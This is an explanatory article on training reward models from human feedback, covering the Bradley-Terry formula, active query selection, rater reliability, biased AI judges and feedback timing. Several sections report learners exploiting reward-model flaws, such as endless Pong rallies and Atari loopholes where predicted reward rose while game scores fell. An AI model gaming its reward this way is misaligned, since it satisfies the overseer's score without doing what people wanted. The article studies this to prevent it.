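# Human feedback for training automated overseers: when to ask, what to show and how to handle unreliable ratings

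## How human ratings train an automated overseer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains machine learning systems on people's judgments, for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for success. The system being trained, the *learner*, can be a simulated robot, a game-playing program or a language model like those behind chatbots. People called *raters* judge a small sample of what the learner produces. A second system, the *learned overseer*, learns from their judgments to judge the rest. The most common learned overseer is a *reward model*, which gives each output a numerical score.

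In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error and needs a reward function, which is a rule written in advance that turns behaviour into points. Such a rule is easy to write for Pong but not for scrambling an egg. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that a simple substitute rule often produces behaviour that collects the points without doing what anyone wanted. People can demonstrate some tasks instead, but few can show a many-jointed robot how to move. Recognising good behaviour is usually easier than specifying or performing it. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), two groups independently built methods on that fact in 2011, inferring the learner's goal from judgments such as "this behaviour is better than that one".

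### Why raters see only a sample

People would take far too long to judge everything a learner does. In the Atari video game experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a learner played for 50 million time steps, which is more than 900 hours of play at 15 steps a second. Cut into clips of 25 steps and paired off, that play would make a million comparisons. At four seconds each, one rater would need about 1,100 hours to judge a single training run of one game. The raters answered only 5,500 *queries* (questions to a rater, usually about which of two outputs is better). Those queries covered at most 275,000 steps, or about 0.5% of the play.

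For language models, the obstacle is more often the cost of human ratings. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised edition September 2026), Lambert puts the price of one human preference judgment at about a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. A judgment by an AI model costs less than a cent.

A reward model also provides scores quickly enough for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the learner after every batch of behaviour and needs scores for that batch immediately. Some earlier methods let the learner improve only while a human trainer was giving feedback. With a reward model, the learner can continue without waiting for people, and raters don't have to be present throughout. Kaufmann and colleagues add that separating the reward model from the learner's training lets engineers test the reward model by itself and lets the learner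 practise on behaviour that no one has rated.

### The training loop

The loop starts when the learner acts, for example when a robot moves, a game program plays or a language model writes. A program picks pairs of the learner's outputs and sends them to raters. Each rater says which output in a pair is better, and the recorded answer is a *label*. An algorithm then fits the reward model to the labels collected so far, so that outputs raters preferred tend to get higher scores. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the learner to earn higher scores from the reward model. The learner's changed behaviour supplies new pairs, and the loop repeats.

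In the 2017 system, the learner kept playing while raters answered and the reward model trained on their answers. The learner's reward therefore changed as new labels arrived, and Christiano and colleagues chose reinforcement learning algorithms partly because these could cope with such changes.

### From answers to scores

A rater gives a choice and the learner needs a number. The usual bridge is the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one output. If the reward model gives output A the score $r_A$ and output B the score $r_B$, then

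$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $A \succ B$ means that the rater prefers A. Suppose that A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then $e^2 \approx 7.39$, $e^1 \approx 2.72$, and the probability is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Chess ratings work in much the same way: the gap between two players' Elo points gives the chance that one beats the other.

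Fitting runs the formula backwards. The labels are known, the scores are not, and the algorithm looks for scores under which the observed labels would have been likely. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss,

$$L = -\sum \left[\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A)\right]$$

where the sum runs over all labelled pairs. If the rater chose A, $\mu_A$ is 1 and $\mu_B$ is 0. If the rater called a tie, both are 0.5, which pulls the two scores together. With scores of 2 and 1, a label for A costs 0.31 and a label for B costs 1.31, so an answer that contradicts the present scores moves them more than one that confirms them. Statisticians know this procedure as logistic regression on score differences.

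Human comparisons determine only the differences between a reward model's scores. Scores of 102 and 101 predict the same rater choices as 2 and 1, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) conclude that engineers must either fix the scale by convention or use only the rankings the reward model produces.

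In games and robotics, a clip's score is the sum of the scores of its steps, so judgments on whole clips end up rewarding individual actions. Over many comparisons, steps that keep appearing in preferred clips get higher scores.

The formula is convenient but fits people only loosely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls it a local approximation to a complex feedback process and warns that the data leave scores underdetermined for outputs unlike those that raters saw. Under the plain formula, the chance of a "wrong" answer approaches zero as the gap in scores grows, but a tired person can press the wrong key on even the most obvious pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10 per cent of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 0.95 and limits the effect of such slips. With a score gap of 10, one contrary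 label adds 10 to the training loss under the plain formula and about 3 under the adjusted one.

### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Human raters watched two clips of one to two seconds each and chose the left one, the right one, "tie" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded pairs marked "can't tell". Each answer took three to five seconds on average. Raters answered 700 queries for each robotics task and 5,500 for each game, which took between half an hour and five hours. They saw less than 1 per cent of what the learner did.

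Most raters were contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm. They were told to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only events they saw in it. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, the better clip was the one where its centre moved further to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. Before rating an Atari game, contractors had to play it for five minutes, because a clip of a second or two makes little sense to someone who has never seen the game.

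With 700 labels, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward function. Results on the games were mixed. Some learners matched ordinary reinforcement learning, others improved but stayed well behind, and on Qbert the learner trained by people never got past the first level. The researchers also taught behaviours that had no reward function. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 queries, which took less than an hour to rate. But each result with human raters comes from a single training run, and in two robotics tasks an author did the rating, so small differences between human and other feedback in these experiments are weak evidence.

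An Atari run cost only about 25 dollars in computing and about 36 dollars for 5,000 labels at the US minimum wage. The researchers concluded that further savings on labels would soon make little difference. That conclusion held for clips that anyone could judge in four seconds.

### The same loop for language models

For a language model, a query is a prompt with two responses. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbots. When a person asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the Ramaphosa answer. Both responses answer the same prompt, which makes the comparison cleaner than in robotics, where two clips usually begin from different situations. The reward model scores the response as a whole. Engineers typically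 build it from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the loop to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, after earlier trials on summarising text. Most of the prompts were requests, from brainstorming to rewriting, that customers had sent to earlier versions of InstructGPT, the model this training produced. Forty hired contractors first wrote example answers and then ranked the learner's responses. Their rankings on 33,000 prompts trained the reward model. The learner then trained on 31,000 prompts without human labels, using only the reward model to score its responses. Raters preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

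Training at this stage must limit how far the learner moves from its starting version. If it moves too far, it can find responses that score well only because of flaws in the reward model. A common remedy is to subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the learner moves away from that version. Many systems also limit each step. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of an algorithm that removes any benefit from changing a response's probability by more than about 20 per cent in one round.

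The loop is now one stage of a longer process. Lambert places it after training on example answers and before reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and code. AI models now supply many of the labels that people once gave, though leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Some newer reward models write a critique of a response before scoring it, instead of only giving a score. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human judgments, was used to train both kinds. Other methods train the learner directly on the labels, without a separate overseer.

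### Why experiments use simulated raters

Much of the evidence about how to gather ratings comes from experiments in which a program, called a *simulated rater*, answers queries in a person's place. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) give two reasons for using one in *B-Pref*, a set of benchmark tasks for this kind of learning. Collecting human answers is too slow for comparing many algorithms, and experimenters can't measure how well a learner has satisfied the reward function in a person's head because they have no access to it. With a simulated rater, the experimenter chooses the true reward, such as a game score, and hides it from the learner. The program answers every query according to that reward, and the experimenter then uses it to grade the learner.

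Perfect simulated answers overstate how well the method works with people, however. On most of their Atari games, Christiano and colleagues found that human labels worked as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer simulated labels. They suspected that the gap came from rating errors, inconsistency between contractors and their uneven pace of work. Lee and colleagues therefore built imperfect simulated raters, which choose partly at random, give more weight to the end of a clip, skip pairs in which nothing good happens, declare ties or flip one answer in ten.

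Conversation has no game score from which to simulate ratings, so *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind, used a large reward model trained on real human feedback. The model scores both responses, converts the scores to a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula and draws an answer at random with that probability. Its answers therefore reflect a single set of preferences and fit the formula by construction. Experiments with this simulated rater can compare ways of choosing and timing queries, but cannot show what happens when raters have different preferences.

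### What the loop leaves open

The designers of the training loop have to decide which outputs raters should see. A language model can write dozens of responses to one prompt, and the designers must choose two for the query. They also need a *feedback schedule*, a rule for spreading the *label budget* (the total number of queries that raters can answer) over the course of training. They might collect all the labels before the learner starts, a batch every few weeks, or a few at a time throughout training. They must also choose whether to ask raters for a comparison, a score, a ranking or a mark on each step of an answer. Finally, they have to decide what the reward model should fit when two raters give opposite answers to the same query.

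Some researchers think raters should answer the queries expected to improve the reward model most. Others think raters should keep judging the learner's current behaviour, because a reward model fitted to old behaviour can score new behaviour inaccurately. When answers conflict, some researchers assume that a correct answer exists and treat inconsistency as error to be estimated and removed. Others treat disagreement as information about how people differ, which would be lost in a single averaged score.

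These views are often combined. The 2017 system picked queries on which several reward models disagreed (which made results worse on some tasks), kept asking for ratings throughout training and allowed for a fixed rate of rater error. Asghari and colleagues combined query selection with continuous updates to both the reward model and the learner. Liu and colleagues describe methods that assume some raters are more reliable than others and pick the query and the rater together.

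Correcting errors and preserving disagreement are harder to reconcile, because both apply to the same conflicting labels. Lambert lists as an open question whether disagreement should count as noise or as a signal. Two labels may conflict because a contractor pressed the wrong key while watching a robot fall over, or because two people want different answers to a political question. Only the first is a mistake, but both look the same in the data.

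## Choosing the questions that should teach the most

A rater's answer teaches the reward model little if the model could already predict it. When the model gives one response a 99 per cent chance of winning, the label carries at most 0.08 bits of information, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The rater spends as long on that query as on one that would change the model. Supporters of *active selection* therefore estimate how much the possible answers to each query would teach the model, and use the label budget on the queries with the highest estimates.

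The case for choosing questions carefully is strongest where labels are expensive. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) give the example of medical assistance, where a single label may need an expert's careful judgment. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) argue more ambitiously that better queries might bring superhuman ingenuity forward by decades. If a language model generates millions of ideas and one is ingenious, a person who would never have had that idea may still recognise it, but pairs drawn at random will almost never include it.

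Selection adds one step to the training loop. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) began each round with 500 prompts and ten responses to each. Ten responses make 45 pairs, so there were 22,500 possible queries. They used a selection rule to compare 20,000 of these with the current reward model and pick between 125 and 1,000 for a simulated rater to label.

### Uncertainty that a label can remove

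The simplest selection rule, entropy sampling, needs only one reward model. If the model predicts that a rater will prefer the first response with probability $p$, the entropy of the answer is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when $p$ is 0.5, so the rule picks the pairs whose predictions are closest to 0.5. A prediction near 0.5 may mean that the model was trained on too few labels for responses of that kind, in which case another label helps. It may also mean that the two responses are equally good, in which case raters will split evenly however many labels the engineers buy.

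An *ensemble* can tell these cases apart. It consists of several reward models trained side by side, which tend to agree where the labels have taught them something and to differ where they have not. Take three reward models and two pairs of responses:

| | Pair A | Pair B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions of the three models | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 |
| Average prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the average | 1 bit | 1 bit |
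| Variance of the predictions | 0 | 0.107 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.35 bits |

Entropy sampling cannot choose between the pairs. Ensemble variance, the rule in the 2017 system of Christiano and colleagues, picks pair B. So does mutual information, which measures how much the label should reveal about which model is right. With $M$ models, it is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions:

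$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

For pair B, the three separate entropies are 0.47, 1 and 0.47 bits. Their average is 0.65, which leaves 0.35.

The 0.35 bits measure how much a rater's answer on pair B reduces the uncertainty about which model is right. Suppose the engineers trust the three models equally at first. If a rater prefers the first response in pair B, Bayes' rule changes the models' weights from a third each to 0.07, 0.33 and 0.60. The opposite answer gives the same weights in reverse order. Either way, the uncertainty falls from 1.58 bits to 1.23. An answer on pair A leaves the weights unchanged, because all three models gave it the same probability.

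Training several large reward models takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to get a spread of predictions with less. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) introduces a method for sampling many plausible versions of a neural reward model, which lets engineers estimate mutual information for it. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, train a single model and then calculate how much the roughly 512 numbers in its final layer could change before the model fits the labels much worse.

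All these rules select pairs on which the reward models are uncertain or disagree, so they miss confident errors that the models share. If every model in the ensemble gives 0.95 to a response that people dislike, entropy is low, variance is zero, and the pair stays at the bottom of the list.

### Why close pairs look most useful

Statisticians measure what an observation teaches about an unknown number by its *Fisher information*. In a Bradley-Terry comparison, the unknown number is the gap between two scores. A small change in the gap changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, and the variance of the label is also $p(1-p)$. Fisher information is the square of the first quantity divided by the second:

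$$\frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)} = p(1-p)$$

The information one label gives about the gap is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an even pair, 0.09 when $p$ is 0.9, and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 16 labels if $p$ is 0.5, and about 84 if $p$ is 0.95. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided query to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which shows little about how good either player is.

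Closeness is only half of what makes a query informative. A reward model's last layer computes a score as a weighted sum of *features*, which are numbers that the earlier layers extract from the response. If $x$ is the list of differences between the two responses' features, one comparison contributes the information matrix

$$p(1-p)\,xx^\top$$

Two nearly identical responses score about the same, but $x$ is almost zero, so the label provides almost no information. The best queries compare responses that differ a lot but still score about the same.

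*D-optimal design*, a method from classical statistics, applies this to a whole batch. It picks the queries whose summed matrices have the largest determinant, because a larger determinant means a smaller range of plausible weights. Suppose a reward model has only two features, length and politeness, and there is money for two labels. Two even pairs that differ by one unit in length alone give a determinant of 0, since the labels would leave the weight on politeness unknown. One even pair that differs by one unit in length alone and another that differs by one unit in politeness alone give 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. If the politeness pair were lopsided, with $p$ at 0.9, entropy sampling would choose the two length pairs, but D-optimal design would still choose the mixed batch because 0.25 × 0.09 is more than 0.

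There are too many possible sets of 500 queries out of 20,000 to check them all, so Shen and colleagues start with all the candidate pairs included, calculate how much the determinant would change if each pair counted slightly less, and keep the pairs with the largest effect. One version of their rule also counts the information from earlier labels, so that a new batch does not repeat an old one. The two versions, both D-optimal, did best of the eight rules they tried with simulated raters.

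### When raters are unreliable on close pairs

The queries that should be most informative in theory are also the ones that people answer least reliably. This is only partly a reason to avoid them, because the Bradley-Terry model already treats answers to an evenly matched pair as coin tosses, and $p(1-p)$ is the information left after allowing for that. An even split among raters is evidence that the two responses are about equally good.

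Errors that the formula leaves out do more damage. If raters find close pairs tiring and guess on half of them, the information in an even pair drops from 0.25 to 0.06, which is less than a careful rater provides on a pair with $p$ at 0.9. Systematic errors are worse, because collecting more labels does not average them out. Suppose raters slightly favor longer answers, by 0.3 points of score. The chance that they pick the longer answer in an even pair rises from 0.50 to 0.57, but if the longer answer already leads by 3 points, the chance rises only from 0.95 to 0.96. Selecting close pairs therefore concentrates labels where small biases have the most influence.

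Selection also depends on the engineers' assumptions about rater error. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) compared four versions of active selection, which used either a correct or a default estimate of rater noise to choose the queries, and either one to learn from the answers. Using the correct estimate to choose queries was particularly important when comparisons were much more reliable than the default implied. The best selection strategy changed with the noise level, so a team that plans to favour close pairs first needs to know how reliably its raters judge them.

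### Searching for the best response

A reward model can be accurate about things that make no difference to the learner. Dwaracherla and colleagues raise this problem with *infomax*, their version of selection by ensemble variance. For each prompt, a language model writes 100 responses, which make 4,950 pairs. The reward model is an *epistemic neural network*, a network with an extra random input. Each value of that input produces a different plausible set of scores, so one network can replace a large ensemble. Infomax computes predictions for every pair under many of these values and picks the pair whose predictions vary most. It may pick a pair containing a response that is certainly bad, because the predictions vary with how bad that response is scored.

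*Double Thompson sampling* looks for good responses instead. It draws one plausible reward model at random and takes the response that model scores highest, then does the same with a second model. If both draws give the same response, it draws again, and after a fixed number of failures it picks the second response at random. A response that no plausible model scores highest can enter a query only through this random pick. This focuses the rater's time on responses that might be the best, and it worked better than infomax in experiments with simulated raters.

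Cercola and colleagues combine the two aims. They draw the first response as in Thompson sampling, then choose its rival by a weighted mix of two scores, one for how strong the rival is and one for how uncertain the outcome would be. Their test took the fewest queries with equal weights, but it was a search for the lowest point of a two-dimensional mathematical function, and the best mix for language models could be different.

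### What the theory guarantees

Zhao and Jun criticise standard optimal design for a related reason. D-optimal design, and the similar G-optimal design, reduce uncertainty about scores without asking whether it affects which response wins. Suppose the estimated gap for one pair is 2, give or take 1.5, and for another it is 0.2, give or take 0.6. The first estimate is less precise, yet its whole range lies above zero, so the order is settled. The second range runs from −0.4 to 0.8 and leaves the order open. Their simple rule asks about the pair with the largest value of

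$$w - |\hat d|$$

where $\hat d$ is the estimated gap and $w$ is the margin of error. The first pair scores −0.5 and the second 0.4.

They prove that the difference can be large. Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, 99 with a gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, a G-optimal rule needs about 10,000 labels to order them all, while the new rule needs about 200. The G-optimal rule needs more because it labels every pair as many times as the hardest one requires.

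For a second, more elaborate algorithm, they prove that the main term in the number of labels is within a certain factor of the minimum any method needs. The factor depends on the largest score gap in the pool: it is about 2.8 for a gap of 3 and about 19 for a gap of 5. The proof assumes that scores are a weighted sum of known features, that raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and that no two responses tie exactly. It also requires the algorithm to ask raters all its chosen queries again at the end, because the statistical bound does not hold for labels whose queries depended on earlier answers. The aim of ordering every pair correctly is also open to question, because it puts most of the labels on near-ties, where a mistake harms the learner least.

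In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) describe an algorithm that collects pairs of behaviours and requests no ratings until the information those pairs could provide has grown by a set factor. It then builds a D-optimal batch one query at a time, adding the pair that most increases the determinant of the information matrix, and stops once the batch is as informative as one label for every pair would have been. Raters can answer the whole batch in parallel. With this algorithm, the learner's average shortfall from the best possible behaviour provably shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

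This proof, too, assumes scores linear in known features, Bradley-Terry raters, and a reinforcement learning algorithm that reliably finds near-optimal behaviour for any reward. Even then it does not guarantee fewer labels, because in the worst case any method with this rate of improvement needs a number of queries proportional to the number of rounds. Selection reduces the number of labels only on favourable problems, such as the simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, which Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested with computer-generated preferences.

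The assumption of fixed features is the one that fits practice least well. In a large reward model, the features change during training, so a design computed for the current features may suit later ones badly. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have not fully studied how good these approximations are for deep networks.

### Choosing whom to ask

The value of a query also depends on who answers it. A common model gives each rater a *rationality* parameter $\beta$, which multiplies the score gap:

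$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A rater with a high $\beta$ almost always picks the response with the higher score, and one with a $\beta$ of zero guesses. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found that asking a less rational rater, meaning one with a lower $\beta$, is often more informative than asking the most rational one available.

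A rater's mistakes show how close two responses are. A perfect rater always prefers A to B, whether A is slightly or far better, but a rater who sometimes confuses similar responses will occasionally choose B if the gap is small. Under this model, one answer carries information $\beta^2 p(1-p)$ about the gap. For a gap of 1, the information is 0.20 when $\beta$ is 1, peaks at 0.44 when $\beta$ is about 2.4, and falls to 0.17 when $\beta$ is 5 and to less than 0.01 when $\beta$ is 10. The size of the gap matters because the learner trains on scores, not on rankings alone.

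For each query, the algorithm of Barnett and colleagues calculates how accurate its reward estimate would be, on average, after each rater's answer, and asks the rater whose answer is expected to make it most accurate. It needs to know every rater's $\beta$ in advance. The result also applies only to mistakes that become rarer as the gap in reward widens. It doesn't cover raters who answer at random on both easy and hard pairs, because their answers carry no information about the gap.

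*Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) estimates $\beta$ instead of assuming it is known, and also accounts for what each rater costs. Suppose an expert with a $\beta$ of 2 charges ten dollars per label and a crowd worker with a $\beta$ of 1 charges one dollar. On a close pair, the expert's answer provides 1 unit of information and the worker's provides 0.25. Ten workers cost as much as the expert and together provide 2.5 units if their errors are independent, but hardly more than a single worker would if they all share a misconception.

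One number per rater is also crude, since a nurse may judge medical answers well and legal ones badly. Liu and colleagues let $\beta$ differ between kinds of prompt and use D-optimal design to choose the prompt and the rater together. A simpler approach is to pick the query first and then rank the raters for it. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes both this approach and joint selection, which often multiplies a query's usefulness by a rater's expected performance and chooses the pair with the highest product.

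All of this assumes that raters differ in skill and not in what they want. If they want different things, repeatedly asking the most informative people can leave others out. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes an alternative that picks raters to represent the range of views in a population. It also argues that selection rules now have to cover whether to ask a person or a language model, and which person or model to ask.

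### Dividing queries between people and AI judges

AI judges are so much cheaper than people that engineers can let them label everything and save the raters for likely mistakes. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, find those mistakes in four steps:

1. A language model labels all the pairs, following a description of the task and a few examples.
2. A reward model trains on these labels.
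3. A program sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support the AI's label. Strong support suggests an easy pair with a correct label. Where the scores strongly contradict the label, the program reverses it without asking anyone. People label pairs from the doubtful region next to those.
4. The reward model trains again on the human labels and the most trustworthy AI labels, and the sorting starts over.

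On two public datasets, one of chatbot conversations and one of summaries, the method matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6 to 7 per cent of the human labels. At a dollar per human label and a cent per AI label, labelling 10,000 pairs would cost about 750 dollars instead of 10,000. Language models trained on the resulting data did better than models trained on human labels alone.

The method relies on the AI judge's mistakes being scattered. If the judge consistently prefers confident answers to correct ones, the reward model will learn that preference and its scores will support the wrong labels. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a sample of the best-supported labels, but the sample is less than 0.1 per cent of the data. This check would show if the judge had misunderstood the task, but it could easily miss a bias that affects one kind of prompt.

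Human labels can also guide the AI judges directly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave its judges nearly the same guidelines as its human raters, along with up to eight already labelled pairs before each new one. Some of the judges could also search the web.

Active selection can make a judge's bias worse. Engineers often *calibrate* a judge by adjusting its probabilities to match human answers on a reference sample. A judge might favour long answers by 10 percentage points on coding prompts and short answers by 10 points on essay prompts. On a sample split evenly between the two, the errors cancel and the judge seems fair. If the selection rule takes 80 per cent of its queries from coding because those prompts score as more informative, the labels lean towards long answers by 6 points. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*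 that selection can bring out hidden bias in this way even after calibration.

Their remedy is to estimate the human reward and the judge's bias together, and to choose queries that help separate them. In the simplest case, with one number for the reward and one for the bias, the useful information is

$$A - \frac{C^2}{D}$$

where $A$ is the apparent information about the human reward, $D$ is the information about the bias, and $C$ measures how far the two overlap. A batch with $A = 10$, $D = 8$ and $C = 8$ looks rich but has only 2 units left after the correction. A batch with $A = 7$, $D = 8$ and $C = 2$ keeps 6.5. The full method also gives more weight to errors in the reward that would change the learner's behaviour.

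Du and colleagues tested it on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbot answers. They used 17 AI judges and 15 budgets, each combining 32 to 512 human labels with 256 to 1,024 AI labels. *Regret*, the estimated loss from training a learner on the resulting reward model, was 29.1 per cent lower than with the same design without the bias correction. Entropy sampling did worse than random choice. But the reward model's accuracy in predicting human votes rose only from 58.21 to 58.27 per cent.

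The correction needs a good estimate of how the judge's preferences differ from people's, and that estimate requires human labels. In a simulation with 960 new labels from the judge and 960 from people, the simpler design had lower regret when there were few past comparisons to learn the bias from. The two designs had equal regret at about 960 past comparisons, and the corrected design had lower regret at 1,920. For the Chatbot Arena test, Du and colleagues learned the bias from 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and AI labels, more than 16 times the largest number of new human labels they tried. They did not count these earlier comparisons in the budgets.

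## Asking throughout training instead of once

Even a carefully chosen query covers only what the learner produces at the time, and training soon changes the learner. Some researchers therefore care more about when raters answer than about which pairs raters see. They want *on-policy* labels, which describe the learner's current behavior rather than an earlier version's.

### Why early labels mislead later

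Suppose people like a chatbot's answers best at 300 words and like them less the further they are from that length, and suppose the reward model is so simple that it can learn only that longer answers are better or that they are worse. At first the chatbot writes between 50 and 150 words. Raters prefer the longer of two such answers, so the reward model learns that longer is better. Training the chatbot to raise its score lengthens its answers to 400 words, then 600, then 1,000, and the score keeps rising. A few dozen labels on 600-word answers would correct the mistake, but a million more on short answers would not, because they would all support it.

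Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make this argument for reward models in general. A reward model can rarely match human judgment on every output, so training finds the best approximation for the outputs that raters labelled. When the learner's outputs change, a different approximation becomes best, and adding labels on outputs like the earlier ones does not produce it. A more flexible reward model would be less affected, but with limited labels it would still have to extrapolate to outputs unlike any that raters saw.

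New labels are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old ones. They refit the reward model from time to time and give each labelled pair the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(A)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(A)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(B)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}(A)$ is the probability that the original learner would write response A, and $\pi_{\text{now}}(A)$ is the probability that the current one would. If the learner is now four times as likely to write A and half as likely to write B, the pair counts double. In a summarising task with a simulated rater, learners trained in three such stages beat the reference summaries 73.6 per cent of the time, against 62.9 per cent for ordinary training.

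Much of that gain probably has a cause other than reweighting. The raw weights vary so wildly that the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, which makes them nearly equal (a weight of a million becomes 1.014). In a set of single runs, about two thirds of the improvement came from a separate change, penalising the learner for moving away from its most recent version instead of its first. Reweighting also cannot give a reward model information about behaviour that is rare in the old data.

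### What happened when all the labels came first

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested the effect of timing with an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. They collected every label at the start of training, and the learners did poorly. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part sometimes produced bizarre behaviour. In Pong, some learners avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to extremely long rallies that kept repeating the same sequence of events. This is probably because a beginner constantly misses the ball and almost never scores, so early clips contain plenty of evidence about missing and little about scoring.

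A frozen reward model can fail even if it has already trained a successful learner. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested this on nine games. Its learners first imitated an expert player and then trained on up to 6,800 labels, 500 of them collected at the start and the rest at a falling rate. The researchers took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new learner on it from scratch. Although this reward model had learned from all the labels before the new learner started, the new learner did not do significantly better in any game than learners whose reward model had kept changing. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. It found loopholes in the reward model, and its predicted reward rose while its game score plummeted.

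The new learner took a different route from the old one and so reached situations the labels did not cover. When labelling continued, raters could mark down a loophole as soon as the learner began to use it often. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models. However, most of their experiments used a simulated rater that knew the game score and so recognised every loophole, whereas a person might be fooled by some.

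### The evidence from language models

Collecting labels later in training usually also means collecting more of them, which makes it hard to tell whether timing or quantity brought the improvement. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) separates the two. In each of four rounds, the current learner gave two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, a simulated rater labelled the pairs, and a new reward model trained on the labels. The learner then restarted from its original version and trained with the new reward model. In one variant, each reward model trained only on the newest labels, so the fourth had no more data than the first. Learners trained with the fourth still did much better. First-round learners collapsed to negative true scores when training took them far from their starting version, and fourth-round learners did not. This variant had only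 four training runs, half as many as the others.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an OpenAI study, compared collecting human ratings in one batch with collecting them throughout training. With 5,000 labels, the two methods worked about equally well for continuing stories, with judges splitting 50 to 50 when the style was happy and 48 to 52 when it was descriptive. For summaries, with 60,000 labels, judges preferred the learner trained on continuously collected labels for 64 per cent of Reddit posts and 65 per cent of news articles. The story continuations were only about a sentence long and a penalty kept the learner close to its starting version, so early labels may have stayed accurate on those tasks. But each condition had a single training run, and chance can produce gaps nearly as large as those for summaries. On the same Reddit posts, for example, judges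 preferred a learner trained on 30,000 labels to one trained on 60,000 in 60 per cent of cases.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) compared two learners, each trained on about 44,000 labeled comparisons. The first learner's comparisons all used responses from early models. The second learner's came in equal parts from those models, from responses that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and from learners trained in later rounds. Raters clearly preferred the second learner. Some of its advantage may be due to the picked responses rather than to when the labels were collected.

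Using a simulated rater, Asghari and colleagues also found that continuous and periodic collection both beat a single batch. Together, these experiments are strong evidence against collecting all the feedback at the start when the learner will change a lot, but they provide much less evidence about how many rounds are enough.

### Spreading the labels over training

Engineers can keep collecting labels in periodic rounds or continuously. Either way, the number of labels per session can stay the same, fall or rise.

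Christiano and colleagues used a falling rate, which they called label annealing. A reward model needs to be fairly good from the start, because the learner can pick up bad habits from a poor one that are hard to undo. It also needs some labels later, when the learner reaches new situations. For the robotics tasks, they collected a quarter of the labels from an untrained learner. After $T$ frames of training, the labelling rate as a fraction of its initial value was

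$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T+2{,}000{,}000}$$

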